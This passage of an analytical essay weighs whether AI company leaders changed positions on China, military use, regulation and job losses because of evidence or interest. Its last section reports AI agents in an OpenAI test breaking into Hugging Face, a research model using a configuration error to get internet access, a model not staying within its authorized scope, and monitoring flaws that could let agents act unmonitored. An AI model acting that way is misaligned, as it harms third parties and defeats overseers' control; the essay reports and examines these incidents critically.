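An example with invented numbers shows how the last two interact. Suppose a Chinese lead would do 100 units of harm, and Tarn, the fictional company, would do 3 units of harm by scrapping its safety reviews. Scrapping them is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by more than 3 percentage points. That is a large effect for one company, because its American competitors are also ahead of China and will stay ahead whatever Tarn does. Defenders can answer that small contributions add up, but the harms add up too. If ten companies each do 3 units of harm and each lower the chance by 1 percentage point, they do 30 units of harm to prevent an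 expected 10.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing that it had removed the second phrase, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new version still prohibited using the service to "develop or use weapons".

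OpenAI did not cite China when it explained the change at the time. It first said that it wanted a clearer and more readable document. In a later email, its spokesperson Niko Felix added that the company wanted to pursue some national security projects, and mentioned building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI said these tools would protect open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such work.

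The DARPA explanation is specific and believable, but it supports a smaller change than the one OpenAI made. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have removed the doubt, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. Felix declined to say whether the remaining rule against harming others covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it didn't help develop weapons "narrowly defined".

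OpenAI gave up a plain rule that outsiders could check, and gained the chance to sell to the Defense Department. The change may also have reduced safety. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the military risks of AI models, warned that the models' errors and biases would make operations less precise and endanger civilians.

Someone could still defend the decision by saying that American forces need the tools China's forces will have. That may be a good reason, but calling it OpenAI's reason in January 2024 would be a rationalization unless some record shows that it was.

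### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google dropped the list in February 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, presents three new "core tenets" and doesn't mention the removal.

Google came closer than OpenAI to making the China argument. It cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead, but it didn't name China. It also said that billions of people now use AI and that governments and standards bodies have published their own frameworks, though neither fact explains why a company should stop ruling out weapons.

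Google replaced the list with a promise to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The first principle in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) already included weighing benefits. But Google had also ruled out certain uses whatever their benefits, and dropping that commitment left it free to consider defense and surveillance work case by case.

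Competition with China is a much better reason for Google to drop its pledge against building weapons than its pledge against surveillance. If democratic armed forces need good AI to deter China, a leading company weakens them by refusing to build weapons. But the surveillance pledge covered only surveillance that broke international norms, and it's hard to see why democracies would need that kind to stay ahead. Google also says it will respect human rights. If it means that, it would have lost little by keeping the surveillance pledge.

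Google didn't name any Chinese capability that had alarmed it or any military project that its pledge had blocked. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether Google had learned something about the competition or had come to want military contracts.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The year before, he had refused Saudi money, citing national security, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

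Amodei had also argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to avoid being overpowered. He could reconcile this with Gulf investment by saying that an American company needs a lot of capital to stay ahead of China. He did write in the memo that staying at the frontier would be much harder without money from the region.

But if Anthropic had refused the money, the Gulf states could have invested it in another American AI company. The United States would have had the same capital to compete with China, and only Anthropic's position among American companies would have been weaker. To justify taking the money, Anthropic would also have to argue that the country is better off if Anthropic stays ahead of those companies. Amodei probably believes that, but it is a claim about his competitors rather than about China.

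Amodei's earlier statement was about democracies and not only about America. If he fears authoritarian power in general, he should also count the enrichment of two more authoritarian governments as part of the harm. He could give it much less weight if he feared only China.

The memo is candid. Writing privately to his own staff, Amodei called the decision "a real downside" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. He didn't claim to have learned that Gulf governments were better than he had thought. Mainly, he had become willing to give up more for capital, and he more or less said so. Anthropic gave up a principle it could have stated in one sentence and gained access to some of the world's largest investment funds.

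### Altman on licenses and prior approval

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman at a hearing in May 2023 whether AI tools like his should need a license. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He said he would be enthusiastic about a new agency to oversee AI, and agreed that it should be able to take licenses away. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, didn't think a new agency was needed.

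Graham also raised China, warning that Congress would "never quite get this right" without dealing with it. Altman answered that there had to be "some sort of set of controls that do have global effect". So he already knew that China was developing AI, and he treated that as a reason to make controls international.

In May 2025 Altman testified again, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the European Union's. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He said that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would use a better product from somewhere else. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he didn't mention licenses and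 said that American-led AI had to prevail over "authoritarian" AI.

Altman can point out that Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process, and that he had never proposed one. At the same hearing he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that risk-based regulation made sense, and told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation wasn't enough. But the licensing he had earlier proposed is a form of prior approval, and he warned Cruz against prior approval without saying that a lighter version would be acceptable.

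Altman came closest to explaining his change of position when he answered Schatz's question. He said that some policy was good, but that learning more about "how the world works" had made him more worried about regulation going too far. He didn't name a law that had gone wrong or a launch that a regulator had delayed. China's progress would have been better evidence. DeepSeek had released R1 four months earlier, and he told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". A leader who had favored licenses when China seemed far behind could reasonably worry about them once the gap seemed small, but Altman didn't say that this had happened to him.

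Altman's answer about standards is harder to attribute to competition with China. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, to set standards for AI. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. All three also wanted America to win. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

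The politics had also changed. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, and a new administration had made removing barriers to AI a priority. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford asking what had changed since 2023. Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

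OpenAI gained from the new position, since it could launch models without waiting for permission and stay on good terms with a government whose help it wanted with data centers and electricity. But its 2023 position wasn't clearly against its interest, because OpenAI had just released the leading model and a licensing agency might have slowed the companies trying to catch up more than it slowed OpenAI. Both positions could have been convenient at the time. OpenAI changed its position again in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national rules.

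### How close China is

Around the start of 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. This is indirect evidence of China's position, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Both estimates came before Kimi K3, which Axios described in the summer of 2026 as having "frontier-level performance". China therefore looks close behind the United States, and closer than it did when OpenAI and Google changed their policies.

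Whether that justifies dropping a safeguard depends on how much time the safeguard takes. A seven-month lead would survive a two-month government review but not a yearlong one. Altman didn't say how long he expected approval to take, so his warning can't be compared with any estimate of the gap. The military and surveillance pledges didn't delay OpenAI's or Google's research. They may have reduced the companies' revenue and kept some useful tools from the armed forces, but the gap between models is a poor measure of either effect.

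A smaller gap between American and Chinese models can also weaken the argument for dropping safeguards. If a Chinese company can match an American model within weeks and let everyone download it, the American company gains only a short lead by giving up its safeguards. The argument is strongest when the American company has a lead worth keeping and could lose it.

Chips are one reason the gap exists. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told the Senate in 2025 that America was ahead in chips but China was catching up, because "you can get a lot done" without the best ones. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from getting around its export controls by using American chips in other countries' data centers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and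 Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

The government isn't consistent about how much a Chinese lead would matter. That same week, President Trump suggested that Nvidia might be allowed to sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such sales would be compatible with wanting to stay ahead, but they are harder to reconcile with the view that the race is so close and so important that safety rules must not slow American companies down.

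### Whether China would hold back

The claim that China will never restrain itself became less certain in late 2026. In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI, reported that the two sides were due to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

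On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda, in which he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Altman took a similar position in 2023 when Graham asked him about drones that select their own targets, saying, "I think we shouldn't allow that."

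Exchanging views doesn't slow anyone down, and neither government has said how it would verify human involvement in the other's decisions. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports China's account that the leaders pledged greater cooperation on AI in November, but Beijing was threatening countermeasures over chips that same week.

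These talks are better evidence about the future than about the four earlier decisions by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nobody in February 2025 could have relied on a dialogue that began nineteen months later. But the talks do show that negotiating is a way to test whether China will refuse to cooperate. Altman had also recommended controls with global effect before he warned the Senate about falling behind.

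### Who pays for taking the threat seriously

A company that believes a Chinese lead would be a disaster should support measures against it, even when they are expensive for the company. There are several such measures, and each is expensive for different companies.

| Measure | Who loses money | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exports of advanced chips | Chipmakers | Amodei asks for tighter limits. Su asks for simple rules that keep American chips easy to buy |
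| Refuse money from authoritarian governments | AI developers | Amodei refused Saudi money in 2024 and sought Emirati and Qatari money in 2025 |
| Refuse Chinese-owned customers | AI developers | Anthropic did so in 2025 |

Amodei's support for chip controls is consistent with his fear of China, but the controls do Anthropic little harm. Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them, so the controls weaken its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for it to buy. In July 2026 he also asked for tighter controls on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic would benefit from these too, since its models are among those others would want to copy.

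Anthropic's decision about customers is better evidence. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate, and estimated that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision may have been partly a sensible way to protect its models from copying, but Anthropic still passed this test, because it gave up paying customers it could have kept. It did worse on capital, where acting on the principle would have meant refusing much more money.

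OpenAI's approach to foreign money avoids the conflict. In written testimony in 2025, Altman offered to help other countries build data centers in exchange for their investment in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. He described this as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership". It could support that leadership, because a country that relies on American AI is less likely to adopt China's. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic in the case of the Gulf, presented foreign investment as having no downside.

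Hardware companies also argue from fear of China, and their conclusion suits them equally well. Su told the Senate that countries that found American technology hard to get would "choose what is available", which might be Chinese. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for both open and closed models, organized the industry's letter supporting open weights, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Smith took a position in between, supporting controls that keep chips from reaching the wrong users in China but wanting to lift limits on how many chips about 120 other countries could buy. Microsoft rents out computing power in many of those countries.

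The main American model developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they would lose little from stricter rules on trade with China, while chipmakers would lose a large market. The disagreement follows these interests closely, which suggests that each side is weighing the evidence in its own favor but doesn't show which side is wrong. Export controls can slow Chinese companies now and also give them a stronger reason to develop their own chips, and a neutral expert would have to judge which effect is larger.

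### Criticism of the race framing

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict, even if the race isn't as real as people say. Each government has more reason to hurry if it hears the other's companies call for victory. Defenders of such talk reply that the rivalry doesn't depend on what American executives say. Cruz pointed out at the 2025 hearing that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

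Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already examined the corner-cutting problem with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build powerful AI, and each can go faster by being less careful. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

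An example with invented risks shows why e matters so much. Suppose a team can be sure of winning if it accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.8. If it holds back, its rival wins under less pressure and accepts only a 5 percent risk, so the team's expected payoff is 0.95 × (1 − e). That is about 0.86 when e is 0.1, so the team should hold back, but only about 0.1 when e is 0.9, so it should race. The two options are equal when e is about 0.16, and anyone who minds a Chinese victory more than that has a reason to race.

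The rival can do the same calculation, so this favors the China argument less than it seems to. Suppose both teams race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes a 20 percent risk. At e = 0.9, each team's expected payoff is 0.44. If both are careful and the winner takes a 5 percent risk, the payoff rises to about 0.52, so even teams that detest each other would do better if both slowed down. On these numbers, fear of a rival is a reason to race if there is no agreement, but it is also a reason to seek one. Companies that cite China usually mention only the reason to race. Defenders of the China argument can answer that an agreement is worth little if nobody can verify it, and that a team that slows down while its rival cheats gets the worst result.

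Critics also complain that nobody has agreed on what counts as winning the race. Smith told the Senate that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts. He noted that 78 percent of people live outside China and the United States, and that the Chinese company Huawei had shown with 5G networks how hard it is to displace the first supplier. Altman's written testimony was about artificial general intelligence, which he expected during Trump's term. Schatz asked the witnesses to remember that the race was supposed to be about American values.

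Competing with China for customers and racing it to build a machine that gives its owner a permanent advantage call for different policies. A company competing for customers may lose some sales if it takes two more months to test a model, but it can win them back, and a reputation for safety might even help it abroad. In the race, a two-month delay could be decisive, but so could a serious mistake in building the machine. An executive who cites the race to argue against a safety rule, and the competition for customers to argue for selling more products, should say which one the rule would make America lose.

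## Forecasts of job losses softened before planned stock market listings

Forecasts about jobs are easier to check than most of the positions AI leaders have revised, because governments publish employment figures every month. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. News reports that month said that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both retreated from their warnings about white-collar work. Of the two, only Altman had said he was wrong.

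### What they forecast in 2025

Amodei made his best-known forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025). He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. American unemployment was then about 4 percent. In a labor force of about 170 million, a rise to even 10 percent would put roughly 10 million more people out of work.

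He gave no probability, and "could" might mean a 5 percent or an 80 percent chance. Axios described 20 percent unemployment alongside rapid growth as a "very possible scenario" in his mind, which suggests that he meant more than a remote risk. His time frame was clearer. One to five years from the interview is May 2026 to May 2030.

Altman was vaguer. In June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away" but that people had always been good at finding new things to do, according to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that he also said AI could already do the tasks of an entry-level employee, which is a claim about ability rather than employment. Barchart reported that in a live interview on the podcast Hard Fork that month, he predicted "real pain" and said whole categories of jobs would disappear.

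But in the same interview, Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, disagreed with Amodei's forecast. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* reports that they thought technology takes longer to spread through society than Amodei was suggesting. He did not give a number of jobs, a date or a probability in any of these reported remarks.

### Altman's concession

On May 26, 2026, Altman told Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is unlikely to cause a “jobs* (2026), which relays Reuters. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Moneywise quotes him as saying that he now understood more about why it hadn't, and that his "intuitions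 were just off". He didn't rule out large losses, saying the risk he had warned about "still may" materialize.

Altman also said he had let AI answer his email and Slack messages, then gone back to answering them himself because people care about their interactions with each other. He told Comyn that this "really updated" him about jobs. It is weak evidence about entry-level work, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him in particular, while few customers care who formats a spreadsheet. He had a much better reason to change his mind in the fact that the job losses hadn't appeared.

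He also conceded a larger error than his public forecast contained. Someone who heard him disagree with Amodei in June 2025 would not have expected many jobs to vanish within eleven months. He may have privately expected more losses than he said, or he may remember his warnings as bolder than they were. In February 2026 he discussed "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but he still expected AI to displace more workers, according to Fortune (2026). In both years he thought AI would destroy some jobs and people would find others. He mainly changed how much he emphasized each point, and perhaps how soon he expected the losses.

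### Whether Amodei withdrew his forecast

At an Anthropic event on financial services on May 5, 2026, Amodei made the remark that reporters treated as his reversal. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because using it had become cheaper.

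The argument depends on how much demand grows. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each contract and AI takes over nine of those hours. She can now handle ten times as many contracts, so her firm will keep all its lawyers busy only if clients want ten times as many. If lower prices triple demand, the firm needs only 30 percent of its lawyers.

Amodei immediately added the caveat that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". When the moderator asked about unemployment of 20 to 30 percent, he was less definite than he had been in 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber*, quotes him complaining that people on Twitter clip only "the most salacious thing".

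The argument about the remaining 10 percent wasn't new either. A post on societas.online quotes Amodei making it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024, before his warning to Axios. He made it again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he explained how farm machinery had once made farmers more productive in this way, then said he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course.

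He had several reasons. AI is improving faster than people can adapt, and it covers so many mental abilities that someone who loses a job in finance may find AI has also taken similar jobs in law and consulting. It also seems to overtake less able workers first, and they can't solve that by retraining. Finally, developers find the tasks a model does badly and train the next one on them, so the 10 percent that the optimistic argument leaves to people keeps shrinking.

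So in May he gave a finance audience the argument he had bet against four months earlier, and only summarized his objections. He had a reason to sound reassuring. Reuters' *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the event to launch ten AI agents for work such as building pitchbooks and drafting credit memos, much of which junior bankers do. However, his earlier warning might have done more to sell the agents to a bank that wanted to cut staff.

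Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* and Rogelberg both say that the two CEOs admitted their predictions were wrong, but neither quotes Amodei admitting it. In June he repeated the warning. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be an intrinsic property of the technology. He proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labor fell permanently, a basic income.

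Amodei may still have become less confident. "Decent possibility" sounds weaker than "bet pretty strongly", but the phrases refer to different claims. In June he was discussing lasting job losses, while his January prediction could also come true if people eventually found work after an unusually painful transition. His description of the original forecast has varied too. In January he wrote first of AI "displacing" half of entry-level white-collar jobs and later of those jobs being "disrupted", which could happen without anyone losing a job. Anthropic's official position is vaguer. In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), Anthropic expects that some displacement may be unavoidable but says it cannot tell how much.

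### What the employment data showed

American unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026 and 4.2 percent in June, well below 10 percent. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center that has tracked the labor market since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, looked for subtler effects. Rogelberg reports that it found no significant change in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed. The lab's April update found no substantial acceleration in disruption caused by AI, according to the Miami Herald.

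According to Fortune, a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February surveyed thousands of executives in four countries, and nearly 90 percent said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. But many employers expect to cut staff later.

Layoffs looked more alarming, because technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May, close to the 124,000 they cut in all of 2025, and several blamed AI. Even if AI had caused all of those cuts, they would amount to about 1 percent of the 10 million job losses that Amodei's lower figure implies. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that AI is expensive, that layoffs help pay for it, and that it has become a convenient excuse for any cut. Axios also reports that openings for software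 engineers on the job site Indeed had risen 18 percent in a year, while openings overall had fallen 4.3 percent. If AI were simply replacing workers, openings for software engineers should have done worse than the rest, because AI is particularly good at writing code.

The best evidence for the warning concerns young people. Stanford researchers led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson called young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI "canaries in the coal mine". In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, noted that hiring of such workers had softened over the previous year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. But McCrory also found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers.

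Both findings can be true. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job doesn't appear in any occupation's unemployment figures. If AI mainly stops companies from hiring beginners, McCrory's comparison could miss much of the damage.

McCrory sounded less alarmed than his chief executive, so he was probably not just repeating the company's message. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a calm report from its economist may have suited it. McCrory also said he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later, which is more useful because other people can check that forecast.

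### How much one quiet year should change a forecast

The data are a good reason for Altman to revise his view, because he says he had expected more losses by May 2026. They are much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast. He had said the losses could take up to five years, and Altman spoke two days before the end of the first year. In January, Amodei had also written that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, so the low job losses that spring were roughly what he expected.

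An invented example shows how much a year without mass job losses should change a forecast. Suppose someone in May 2025 saw a 50 percent chance of mass job losses by May 2030, equally likely to come in any of the five years. Each year then has a 10 percent chance, and there is a 50 percent chance of no mass job losses by then. After one year without them, 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points are for losses, so the forecast should fall to 44 percent.

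| No mass job losses by | Chance that they still come by May 2030 |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 50% |
| May 2026 | 44% |
| May 2027 | 38% |
| May 2028 | 29% |
| May 2029 | 17% |

The evidence should count for more if job losses build up gradually, because early signs should already have appeared. The softer hiring of young workers may be one. If the losses come suddenly, steady employment figures beforehand are only weak evidence against the forecast. Axios described Amodei and others as fearing that employers would see the savings "almost overnight". That fear may be reasonable, but it also means the forecast can't be proved wrong until very late.

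So the data supported a modest change, and Amodei would have overreacted if he had withdrawn his forecast because of them. The data also don't explain why Altman conceded when he did. The evidence had been accumulating for three years, and he was still predicting more displacement in February, the month of the executive survey.

### The planned listings

Rogelberg reports that both companies were preparing to list their shares in 2026, each at an estimated valuation of $1 trillion. On May 28, two days after Altman's interview, Anthropic announced it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* says the two men changed their tone "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs", or initial public offerings. Business Chief says pension funds and asset managers want predictable growth, and that a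 company expected to cause mass unemployment could attract regulators' attention.

Other commentators suspect different interests. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take* treats Altman's concession as crisis management in response to public hostility. Lichtenberg thinks Amodei may have changed his mind because of new evidence, or may have found optimism more useful while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and facing possible regulation.

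Critics had also called the original warnings self-serving. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that skeptics responded, "You're just hyping it up." Software that could replace half of a company's junior staff sounds very valuable, and he gave that interview after a day on stage promoting his company's products. But if he was advertising when he warned about job losses and reassuring investors when he sounded hopeful, self-interest can explain whatever he says. It would have explained a louder warning in May 2026 equally well, so the softer one is not evidence for it.

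Critics can fix this by predicting what an interest will lead someone to say. For example, they might predict that chief executives will play down job losses as a listing approaches. Altman did, but Amodei went back to warning about them within weeks of the reports about Anthropic's listing. His co-founder Chris Olah had also spoken of a "real possibility" of displacement "at very large scale" in the same week as Altman's interview. Both companies had planned listings, so that alone can't explain why their leaders said different things.

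A critic could reply that the companies have different customers. Anthropic sells largely to businesses and benefits from a reputation for being frank about danger, while OpenAI depends more on ordinary people, who would rather not hear that they will lose their jobs. This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had offered it before May. Altman should sound more worried once OpenAI has sold its shares if he was reassuring investors, but he should stay optimistic if he was reassuring customers.

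Amodei's tax proposals count slightly against the idea that his warnings are only advertising. In 2025 he suggested that AI companies pay the government about 3 percent of their revenue from each use of a model, and conceded that this was "not in my economic interest". In June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to tax AI companies to fund a basic income. But such a tax would cost Anthropic nothing until a legislature passed it, and Anthropic's competitors would have to pay it too.

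The listings could provide better evidence than the interviews. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a general warning about unemployment would reveal little. A specific estimate of how many jobs a company expects its products to replace would be more informative, especially if it differed from what its chief executive had said in public.

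## Turns toward caution in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training, held back models and asked governments to restrain them. These steps appear to go against the companies' financial interests, which should be rare if AI leaders' views only ever moved toward revenue. Some of the steps were expensive, but others cost almost nothing, and a company that cared only about money might also have taken several of them to avoid lawsuits, calm the public or restrict competitors.

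### OpenAI's pauses

In mid-July, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says the company stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

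In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

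Both pauses came soon after specific evidence and addressed the problem it revealed. But OpenAI could have made them without anyone there changing their mind, because fear of lawsuits would justify a pause as well as concern for safety would. The company had reason to fear lawsuits. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In November California sued the company, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came too late to cause either pause, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated a similar one.

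The September pause is better evidence of caution than the August one. Hugging Face had told the public about the July attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have continued as normal in August. In September it could have tried to fix the configuration error quietly and keep training, although a leak would have been damaging by then. It would help to know whether OpenAI has ever stopped training over a problem that outsiders were unlikely to find.

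The pause was also fairly cheap. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $1.5 billion every 11 days. The idle hardware must have cost far less than that, because the pause covered only the most capable models.

OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, a condition that only its own staff could judge. On October 22, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

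### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

OpenAI's decision to hold back an upgrade to its leading model is stronger evidence than its shelving of erotica, and much stronger than any statement about safety. The upgrade was worth much more than erotica, and the concern came from the company's own tests. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, and customers might sue over it. OpenAI also gave up only the extra revenue from the newer version, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released at the start of the month.

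The test results and the score OpenAI would require before a release would help distinguish between the two explanations. If OpenAI released the model after a competitor pulled ahead, and the test results had not improved, safety would seem to have been the smaller reason for withholding it.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

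Both reasons were new. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. METR later gave his first reason some independent support, finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His second reason was more convenient, since the worst incident had happened at a competitor. But he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and said every company should act as if the attack had been its own.

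Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account Anthropic would lose little commercially from the other steps if its competitors joined in.

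A company loses less from a pause that its competitors share than from one it takes alone. Suppose that Tarn and its only competitor are each about to release a better model. If Tarn alone waits three months, its customers can switch to the competitor. If both wait, the customers have no better model to switch to, and Tarn loses only the extra sales its new model would have brought. The leading company may even gain, because the agreement protects its lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier when Amodei made his proposal.

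Alberto also mentions the view that the essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's listing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. Public alarm could also have prompted the essay, since Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned four days earlier with a widely read warning. Dated drafts of the essay would show whether Amodei reached his conclusion before the alarm spread.

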